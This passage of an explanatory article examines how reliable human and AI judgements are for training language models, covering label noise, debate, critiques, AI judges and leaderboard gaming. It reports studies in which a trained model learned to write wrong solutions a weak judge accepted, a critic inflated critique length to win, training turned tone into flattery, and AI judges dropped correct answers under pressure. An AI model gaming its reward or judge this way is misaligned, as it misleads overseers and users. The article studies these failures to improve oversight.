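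They also prove a more reassuring result under a smoothness condition. Roughly, once an option has become less attractive as some value increases, a further increase can't make it attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the average difference between the model and the person's real behaviour. The highlighted reply follows this pattern. The false difference in quality is 1.10 if highlighting leads 75 per cent of raters to choose A, 0.20 if it leads 55 per cent to do so, and 0.04 at 51 per cent.

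Hong and colleagues tested this with records of ten people trying to land a spacecraft in a game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The algorithm's estimate of where they were trying to land improved as the researchers made their model closer to how people actually played. Chan's more alarming results are compatible with this, because a short-sighted person behaves very differently from a noisily rational one.

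However, the researchers knew where the landing pad was, and their theorem assumes that the data would identify the right values if the model were correct. They set aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They also point out that acting on slightly wrong values can do a lot of damage in some environments.

### Changing β for each label

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rationality parameter but gives every label its own value. One of its examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

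First, a language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability *D* that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then turns this estimate into a β between 0 and 1:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of *D* at which β is one half, and *k* sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30, so a choice with a *D* of 0.2 gets a β of almost 1, and one with a *D* of 0.5 gets 0.05. The reward model then trains on all the choices, each with its own β, and the language model trains against the reward model.

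Lowering β for everyone would enlarge the recorded differences, as it did for the highlighted reply. Lowering it only for selected labels reduces their influence relative to the others. Suppose three raters give the popular wrong answer about Linda and one gives the right answer. With a β of 1 for all four, the wrong answer leads by 1.10. If the three wrong choices have a *D* of 0.5 and the right one has a *D* of 0.2, the right answer leads by about 2.5. But if the judge swaps these two values, the wrong answer leads by about 4.7, which is much worse than leaving β at 1 for everyone.

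Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. Each question had a correct answer and one typical of the bias. They simulated the raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of comparisons. Before training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct after training with β = 1 | Correct after training with a separate β for each label |
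|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the first row, half the labels favour each answer, so they contain no information about which is correct, and the gain must come from the judge and its set-up. The judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2 per cent of validation pairs, close to the trained model's 82.7 per cent. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β. A reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts would have been a more informative comparison, since it might have done just as well without any human labels.

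The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards, and reversed those verdicts. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, the model's accuracy rose by over 80 points. For the four on which it was less than 55 per cent accurate, there was almost no gain. Horter and colleagues note that the judge did no further harm even on these four, but a model that is right 1.8 per cent of the time can hardly become less accurate.

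A second experiment used 205 questions, only 21 of them for testing. The method reached 49.2 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 per cent for a fixed β, but its lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant. The experiment also showed that the judge has to assess the rater's choice. When it assessed only whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, accuracy fell to 9.4 per cent, because the method then also discounted raters who had avoided the bias.

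The method suits questions like the one about Linda, where logic determines the answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they intervene only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. The disease problem meets that condition, but those experiments don't show which of Priya's choices was the mistake, so a judge that picked one would be making its own normative assumption.

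### Random errors and errors that depend on content

Random label errors are easier to correct. Suppose each label has the same chance ε of being flipped, whatever the replies contain, which *ROPO* (2024) describes as the standard assumption. If 70 per cent of raters truly prefer A and 10 per cent of labels are flipped, 66 per cent of the labels will favour A. The team can recover the true share:

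true share = (recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.70

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds the same correction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If L(A over B) is the usual penalty when the label says that A is better, the corrected penalty is:

[(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

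With an ε of 0.2, the correction multiplies the penalty for the recorded preference by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the penalty for the opposite preference. On average, the effect of the flipped labels cancels out. In the paper's experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the corrected method performed better with noisy labels than ordinary DPO. The correction fails when ε is 0.5, because the labels are pure noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real noise between 0.05 and 0.2. A team can estimate its own rate with a repeat test.

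Uncorrected random errors still do damage. In the simulations in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), they were the main reason that optimising harder eventually made the model worse, and flipping 25 per cent of the labels was enough to cause this decline.

Correcting for random errors makes the bias worse when the errors consistently favour one side. If the team assumes that 10 per cent of the choices were flipped at random, it will adjust the highlighted reply's share from 75 to 81 per cent, which increases the false difference in quality from 1.10 to 1.47.

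Errors can also depend on how close the replies are in quality, without favouring any particular feature. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates labels that are more likely to be wrong when the options are close, which is how noisily rational people behave. A preference for long or flattering replies is harder to correct, because the algorithm needs information about which feature caused the error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features of the text to estimate the chance that each comparison's label was flipped. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) uses extra data sets built to display a known bias, such as pairs in which the preferred reply is much longer. Someone has to choose the features for the first method and build the examples for the second.

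A small set of carefully chosen examples can also help find suspicious labels in real data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each training label pushes a reward model away from the right answers on such a set. The researchers applied this to Anthropic's data and asked people to check the 100 most suspicious labels without seeing the original choices. For length bias, the checkers considered 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. Deleting every flagged label would therefore remove about as many labels that the checkers did not consider wrong as labels that they did.

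Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers stop a reward model from favouring longer replies, training may reinforce related features more strongly, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. It also cites a 2025 study in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer reply.

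A team should therefore test a length correction on more than length. Suppose it compares the reward model before and after the correction on three sets of 300 pairs:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a reply padded with empty sentences | 68% | 51% |
| Prefers a longer reply with information the user needs | 90% | 74% |
| Prefers a reply that agrees with a user's factual mistake | 40% | 52% |

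The preference for padding has almost disappeared, but the model now undervalues useful detail and is more likely to flatter. The margin of error on each change is 8 points or less, so neither side effect is likely to be due to chance. The team could try a weaker correction, or apply it only to pairs where independent readers agree that the extra sentences add nothing.

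## Improving the judgements before relying on them

In the last example, the team tried to repair labels that raters had already given, and its correction for length made the reward model more likely to flatter. A team can instead try to collect better labels by changing the question, the raters or the help they get. The right change depends on the fault. A clearer question can help a rater who understands "helpful" differently from everyone else, but a rater who lacks the facts needs more information.

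### Clearer questions

A "don't know" button reduces non-attitudes by letting people with no view say so. Survey answers shift dramatically when people have this option, which shows that they use it but not that the remaining answers are better. Some people who do have a view may press it to save effort. A team can check by asking the raters who press it to guess anyway, then asking them again two weeks later. If their yes-or-no guesses match only half the time, like coin tosses, the button was removing random answers. If they match 75 per cent of the time, many of these raters had a view that the button was hiding.

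To counter framing effects, a team can give every rater both wordings, which removed the effect in Druckman's experiment. This is better than showing half the raters one wording and half the other. Splitting them keeps the wording from biasing everyone in the same direction, but the average of two distorted answers can still be distorted. In the disease problem, 72 per cent chose the certain programme under one wording and 22 per cent under the other. The average is 47 per cent, but there is no evidence that 47 per cent would choose it if wording had no effect.

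Explicit criteria help when raters understand a word such as "helpful" differently, a difference that a repeat test can't detect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters in interviews what they think a criterion means, or testing statistically whether different groups interpret it differently. The team could then replace "Which reply is more helpful?" with separate questions about accuracy and kindness. Two raters who disagreed about the replies to the nervous presenter may well agree on both.

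Somebody still has to decide how much accuracy and kindness should each count. If the team tells raters to put accuracy first, the raters will agree more often because they are following the same instruction, but they won't be better at judging what the presenter needed as a result.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Many teams respond to noisy labels by dropping the noisiest raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority harm label changed on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The choice of raters therefore affects the labels, but this result doesn't show that the new labels are better, because those prompts have no answer key.

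Any change to a panel will reverse some close votes. Suppose five raters label requests on which opinion is evenly split, and the team drops two of the five at random. The original vote is 3–2 on 62.5 per cent of these requests. Dropping two raters reverses a 3–2 vote 30 per cent of the time, so about 19 per cent of the labels change even though neither rater was removed for a good reason. Few data sets consist entirely of such close calls, but a team that filters its raters should compare the results with those from dropping the same number at random.

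The filter in PluriHarms also raised the average harm score, because the less consistent raters it removed had given lower scores. If those raters were too lenient, the labels improved. But if the stricter raters were consistently misreading requests like the programmer's question about killing a frozen process, the filter removed some of the people who would have outvoted them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

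They also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency. A team therefore can't use a questionnaire to screen out inconsistent raters before the work begins. It has to filter them by how they rate, and then test that filter on items with known answers.

### Paying and training raters

Incentives are a remedy for carelessness. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ranked their judges on a leaderboard with a score designed to reward honest confidence:

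score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round of argument. A judge who is 70 per cent sure and reports 70 per cent scores −0.88 on average, before the deduction for extra rounds. Exaggerating to 90 per cent lowers the average to −1.10, because the penalty for being confidently wrong is so large. All the judges worked under this scoring system, so the study can't show how much it helped.

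Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, compared people with and without an incentive. They asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and let them consult an AI system. Half knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, which made no significant difference to their accuracy. But they would earn it only if an AI system imitating their way of questioning improved its accuracy by ten percentage points on 72 other questions, so the bonus was only distantly related to their own answers. Nobody earned it, although one person's conversations raised the system's accuracy from 75 to 84.9 per cent.

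A more direct payment might work better, but in the experiments on gambles, people reversed their preferences even when their answers affected their pay. Paying for accuracy also requires a correct answer to check against. On a moral question, a team could only pay raters for agreeing with someone, which would encourage them to guess what that person thinks.

Training raters to recognise biases has some experimental support. In 2015, the psychologist Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that a single session with an instructional video or a computer game reduced several biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). Much of the improvement lasted at least two months. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, worked better than the videos.

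The researchers measured the improvement with questions designed to reveal the biases they had taught people about, but raters have to notice the same biases during ordinary work, without any cue that they are being tested. Training can also make people overcorrect. After a lesson about length, raters may mark down long replies that contain useful detail. To check for this, a team can train a randomly chosen half of its raters, then give all of them some replies with empty padding and others with necessary detail. The training has worked only if the trained raters mark down the padding and not the detail.

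Specialists can contribute knowledge that other raters lack, but only on the kinds of cases where they have had good feedback. A security expert can judge a program's weaknesses better than a web developer can, but has no comparable advantage in judging whether a chatbot should help someone deceive a friend.

### Discussing a case before deciding

Group discussion should help when each member knows something the others don't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested group discussion in a study of 507 people. Participants read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 about a little-known scientific or technological development, and chose the answer they believed. Participants in one condition then discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator.

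The discussion made no difference. Of these people, 63.0 per cent were right after reading the debate and 62.2 per cent after talking it over. Everyone in a group had read the same debate, so they may have had little to tell one another. Groups whose members bring different knowledge might gain more.

Carro and colleagues report larger gains from simply counting votes. When they combined individual answers into group decisions, the majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debates and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

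Much of that gain comes from the arithmetic of majority voting. In the two conditions that supplied the votes, about 47 per cent of individuals were right before the debate and about 61 per cent afterwards. If three such people vote independently, the majority will be right about 46 per cent of the time before the debate and 66 per cent afterwards. Voting magnifies whichever answer most members favour, so it exaggerates any improvement that crosses 50 per cent. After the debate, the simple vote was only slightly more accurate than the individuals.

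### Splitting a question into smaller parts

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that AI developers need experiments on people because any method that learns from human judgement depends on how real people reason. They expected some problems to appear only when people discuss realistic questions about values in ordinary language. The AI systems of the time couldn't do this well, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI's part.

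They also distinguished several reasons someone might answer wrongly. The person may be biased, lack specialist knowledge, or face a question that takes more thought than anyone has time to give it.

Paul Christiano's *iterated amplification* is a proposal for answering questions too big for one person. The person breaks the question into smaller ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole process, and the person uses copies of that assistant on harder questions. The hope is that each person only has to judge something small and familiar.

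A rater who can't assess a 5,000-line program could assess 100 functions of 50 lines each. But if each verdict has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37 per cent. Taking the majority verdict of three raters on each function raises it to 97 per cent, provided the raters don't tend to make the same mistakes.

Some faults also appear only when the parts are combined. One function may return a distance in metres while the next expects feet, and each will look correct to someone who sees only that one. The method therefore needs people to check how the parts fit together, which may be the hardest job.

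Moral questions don't always break down into familiar parts either. Maya could ask separately whether the creatures in her game feel pain, whether anyone will ever load the saved file, and how much computing power it would take to keep them running, but she would still have to decide whether stopping them for ever is as bad as killing them, a question as unfamiliar as the one she began with. Researchers have also tested this method on people much less than they have tested debate.

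### Critiques and debates

A written critique points out a possible fault so that the rater doesn't have to find it unaided, but the critique may be wrong. In a *debate*, as the term is used in AI safety, two AI systems argue for different answers and reply to each other, and a human judge picks the winner.

In Irving and Askell's example, one system recommends Alaska for a person's holiday and another recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of the passport, but can easily judge the objection and the reply. If each side always raises the strongest objection it can find, winning one exchange is evidence that the answer would also hold up against the objections nobody raised.

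Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Irving and Askell warned that this depends on the judge. Judges who change their minds when a bias is pointed out may reach better answers through debate, but those who welcome any argument for what they already believe may end up more biased than before. Irving and Askell suggested that debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability, though they called this an intuition.

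Michael and colleagues provided the first clear evidence that debate can help human judges. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they hadn't read but the debaters had. The debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after questioning a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

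The mistakes suggest ways to improve the method. In 46 per cent of them, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33 per cent, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. A rule requiring another round whenever the judge switches sides would be easy to test. When GPT-4 served as both the debater and the adviser, debate had no advantage.

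In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used stories from the same collection but a later model, GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time unaided, 78 per cent with one adviser and 88 per cent with a debate. The team had kept 21 of 30 trained judges, selecting them by how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. This avoided using the correct answers to choose the judges, but it could favour people who shared the same mistakes.

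Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate when they heard a debate, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser. A clever argument for the wrong answer misled the judges less when an equally capable opponent could reply.

Despite that result, oversight may not keep up as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues with four kinds of oversight game. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

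### Missing facts and poor reasoning

The judges in the story experiments may have reasoned well but not known what happened in the story. People who had read the stories answered about 89 per cent of the questions correctly, almost the same share as Khan's judges after a debate. Debate gave the judges nearly everything they would have gained from reading the story, but the result is little evidence of whether it helps people who have all the facts and draw the wrong conclusion.

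Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separated these cases in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions and AI models in place of human judges. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see a text that contained the answer, but showing the judge the text helped more. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters had no extra text, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

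Two newer experiments tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. The AI advisers could cite scientific sources.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4 per cent before, 60.0 after). Despite that small overall change, the single adviser did a lot of harm when arguing for the wrong answer, because judges who had been right at first kept the right answer only 49 per cent of the time. The advantage of debate was 15 points for people with mainstream views but only 5 points for sceptics, and the 5-point advantage could have been due to chance.

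Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know about. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s was about research rather than restricting an existing market. About half the participants held the true general belief and half the false one. The table compares the human results of all four studies.

| Subject | Correct without help | Correct after one adviser | Correct after a debate |
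|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen stories, human debaters (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Unseen stories, AI debaters (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61% (adviser group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known technologies (2026) | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

The gain in the last row is weaker evidence for debate than its size suggests, because the debate group started well below 50 per cent. Guessing at random would also have raised its accuracy to about 50. With about 90 people in the group, the final 58 per cent has a margin of error of 10 points, so it could be chance. The people who later joined the discussions had read the same kind of debate, and 63 per cent of them were right before they talked. Together, the two groups were right about 61 per cent of the time, which is clearly better than guessing.

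The study is weaker evidence that debate beats a single adviser, since the 9-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. It gives better support for sorting answers by people's confidence. Of those who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate, 74 per cent were right. A team could accept confident answers and send the rest to specialists, though if it required 85 per cent confidence it would accept only 28 per cent of the answers.

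### When the AI is usually right

All four studies compared debate with an adviser who was wrong about half the time. Real AI systems are usually right more often than that, and users know it. Recchia and colleagues therefore told people that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. When asked directly, it gave the right answer to three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to it.

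People who read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 69 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither group beat the AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time. But those who read both arguments did better than the others on the questions the AI got wrong. That analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, though the result makes sense, because seeing a case for each answer made people less inclined to adopt the AI's.

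The earlier *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) was more optimistic. It found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant or the people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. This strategy works only as long as people know things the AI doesn't.

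Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether critiques help. Suppose raters judge correctly on 90 per cent of the questions an AI gets right and 20 per cent of those it gets wrong. With critiques, these figures become 82 and 50 per cent. If the AI is right on a share *q* of questions, the raters' overall accuracy is:

without critiques = 0.90q + 0.20(1 − q)

with critiques = 0.82q + 0.50(1 − q)

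Raters are equally accurate with and without critiques when *q*, the share of the AI's answers that are right, is 0.79. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, critiques reduce raters' overall accuracy from 86.5 to 80.4 per cent, while a rater who accepted everything would score 95. Yet the critiques raise the share of the AI's mistakes that raters catch from 20 to 50 per cent. A team that wants to find mistakes should measure that share, along with how many good answers raters wrongly reject.

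Giving raters time to look things up doesn't solve the problem either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people could check long AI answers online, and they became more confident even in the wrong ones.

Before paying for debates, a team can find out whether its raters lack facts or reason badly. It gives some raters only the question, others the question and a neutral summary of the relevant facts, and others a debate. Suppose each group gives 400 answers to each kind of question:

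| What raters receive | Questions about long contracts | Probability puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 58% correct | 55% correct |
| Question and relevant facts | 86% correct | 57% correct |
| Question and debate | 82% correct | 70% correct |

The margin of error on each difference is 7 points or less. For the contracts, the raters mainly needed to see the right clauses, and a summary worked at least as well as a debate. The puzzles already contained all the facts, so the summary added almost nothing, but the debate exposed some faulty reasoning.

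Neither table can show how well debate works on a question like Maya's, because every question in these experiments had a correct answer. Maya could learn something new about the creatures from a debate, or notice a contradiction in her views. But if she then sided with one debater, her choice alone wouldn't show that the debater was right.

### Using AI judges

AI judges don't get tired, and they cost far less than people, so a team may prefer to replace its human raters with them. Wu tested 15 AI judges in a version of the swapped-choice experiment. Each model chose between two replies and gave a reason. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other reply and asked what made that reply better. Nine models accepted the false report at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time.

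The human workers did much worse, missing 91 per cent of the swaps, but the models had an easier task. Their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, while the workers saw a page with only one reply. When the models gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5 per cent of false reports to accepting 51.7 per cent, though six models still caught nearly all of them.

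Wu also told the models correctly what they had chosen, but pressed them to change their minds. Across 13 models, the median acceptance rate was 91.4 per cent. (Wu left out two because of a flaw in their test.) A model can therefore be told correctly what it chose and still abandon that choice when someone objects. An AI judge scoring a list of replies may never face a user's objection, but a reply could contain text that presses for a high score. Newer models may resist better, so a team should run both tests on the judge it plans to use.

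Debate doesn't reliably improve AI judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Discussion between AI judges also had mixed effects, and worked better in varied panels than among copies of one model. The researchers instructed some judges to hold true beliefs and others false ones, then put them in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models with varied personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time.

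Training is a harder test of an AI judge than a single evaluation is. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

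The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic. The judge read each solution together with a critique, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when a program checked the answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Slower training may partly explain this, since the version with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half its training on solutions.

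The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevented the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. Human raters are also swayed by length, so a team that gives them AI-written critiques should probably set a limit too.

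Written principles reduce the number of human judgements a team has to collect. In *constitutional AI*, a method introduced by Anthropic, an AI model judges replies against a list of principles instead of imitating thousands of individual ratings. But people still have to choose the principles and decide which matter more when they conflict. For example, a principle that favours honest replies may conflict with one that favours kind replies when a nervous presenter's slides are bad. If people don't decide which matters more, the AI judge will, and the team will need human judgements to check whether it decided well.

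Automatic checks also depend on human choices. The program that checked the mathematics looked only at the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning got full marks. For software, someone has to write the tests, and a program can pass them all and still have a security hole that nobody thought to test for. Principles and checks are easier to inspect than ratings, because a team can discuss ten principles one by one, while 33,000 rankings are too many for that. But a mistake in one principle can affect every reply the judge scores.

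## Deciding what a set of human judgements can be used for

Some errors remain even with clearer questions, better raters and debates, so the team still has to decide which uses can tolerate them. This depends on how much harm a wrong judgement would do, how hard anyone optimises against the judgements, whether another check could catch a mistake, and whether the team could undo the result.

If a panel of ordinary users picks the better of two replies 90 per cent of the time, their judgements are probably good enough for training a chatbot's tone. A slightly stiff reply does little harm, and the developer can retrain the model if users complain. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, count writing among the tasks that people supervise well, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes an answer good. The main danger is that optimising too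 hard can turn a friendly tone into flattery, so the developer should test for flattery separately.

The same panel is not reliable enough to certify medical advice, because its 90 per cent figure may not hold for questions about doses and a patient can't undo an overdose. But a pharmacist can look up the dose, so the team can ask the panel whether the explanation is clear and ask the pharmacist whether it is correct.

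Now suppose the developer asks the panel whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that define the trained model. Anyone can copy published weights, so the developer can't recall them. A large majority in favour would show what people want, but if they turned out to be wrong, the developer couldn't correct the mistake. The developer would therefore also need evidence from outside the panel, such as tests of what the model can do, and a reason to decide now instead of waiting.

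### Finishing the labelling project

The team labelling 10,000 requests as harmful or harmless now uses the majority label of three raters. It has tested this method on three groups of 400 requests with known answers, so the margin of error for each group is at most 5 percentage points.

| Requests | Wrong labels | Wrong labels with unlimited raters (calculated) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8% | 5% | Use the labels |
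| Unfamiliar | 27% | 25% | Collect new labels from specialists |
| Written to mislead | 45% | 45% | Add another check, and abstain if it settles nothing |

The third column shows why hiring more raters won't solve the problem. More raters would remove the slips but leave the settled mistakes. The column uses the same calculation as the programmers' test and assumes that a majority of three raters slips 3.5 per cent of the time in every group, as in the pilot.

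The team can use the familiar labels to train a filter that decides which requests a chatbot refuses. Some users will be refused needlessly, but they can appeal, and the team can correct the label. The team should still check whether the remaining mistakes are mostly needless refusals or harmful requests that get through.

The team needs specialists to label the unfamiliar requests. If specialists were wrong 10 per cent of the time, 90 of the project's 900 unfamiliar requests would have wrong labels, instead of 243. Until the specialists have finished, the team can leave these requests out of the training data. But the filter will still receive such requests after release and will extrapolate from the familiar ones, so it needs a way to pass them to a person.

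Labels are barely more accurate than coin tosses on the misleading requests, such as one for a poison recipe disguised as a question about pest control. The team needs a check that doesn't depend on how innocent the request sounds. For example, it could ask a chemist what someone could do with the answer. If the chemist can't tell either, the team should record no label and the chatbot should withhold the dangerous details.

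The team knows which requests in the test are misleading because it wrote them. Real requests aren't labelled, so the team has to select them by something it can see, for example by sending every question about highly toxic chemicals to the chemist. Many honest students will then wait longer for an answer.

### What the overall error rate hides

Suppose that 90 per cent of the project's requests are familiar, 9 per cent are unfamiliar and 1 per cent are misleading. The overall error rate is:

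0.90 × 8% + 0.09 × 27% + 0.01 × 45% = 10.1%

The team could truthfully report that its labels are about 90 per cent accurate, although they are almost useless on disguised requests. Overall accuracy could even improve while the labels became more dangerous. A new panel that was wrong on 6 per cent of familiar requests, 27 per cent of unfamiliar ones and 60 per cent of misleading ones would have an overall error rate of only 8.4 per cent.

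Among the 10,000 requests, the original panel makes about 1,008 mistakes, only 45 of them on misleading requests. If each of those 45 mistakes does 100 times as much harm as any other mistake, together they account for 82 per cent of the total harm. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about ten misleading ones, far too few to measure the panel's error rate on them, so the team has to test misleading requests separately.

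Even the 45 per cent may be too low. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in *Cognitive Science*, its research agenda on human supervision, that auditors find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. Raters who meet one disguised request in 100 may miss a larger share of them than raters whose test batch was full of them.

The mix of inputs can also change. Suppose the same panel judges a chatbot's replies with the same error rates, and the team trains the chatbot on the verdicts. Training rewards replies that the panel wrongly approves, so unfamiliar and misleading replies may become more common.

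| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Misleading | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 10.1% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 21.1% |

The overall error rate doubles even though the panel is no worse at judging any group. A team that measured 10.1 per cent before training therefore can't assume the figure still holds afterwards. It has to sample the new replies and sort them into groups again.

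### Public leaderboards

Companies compete for human approval on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). Users compare two anonymous replies and vote, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation on the LMArena leaderboard. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, it came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users then noticed that the public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen on the leaderboard. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the tuned model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted replies.

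In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". But Meta had labelled it "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. When the operators tested the released model, it ranked well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*. The votes may have accurately recorded what people liked, but they were about a model the public couldn't use.

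The operators also try to correct for style. LMArena describes statistical methods that split preference into parts such as tone, formatting and helpfulness. One way is to add terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, like the term for a highlighted reply. A model then gets less credit for wins that the length of its replies would predict. Like other length corrections, this may also penalise useful detail.

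### The dispute over private testing

Companies can also gain an advantage by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data covering two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, and they say the company's experience of entering its own models prompted the study.

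In a test on Arena, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company can gain by publishing the luckier score. With margins of error of about 21 points, the higher-scoring of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 21 points too high.

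The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures are hard to reconcile, because more versions should produce a larger gain. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena calculates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in.

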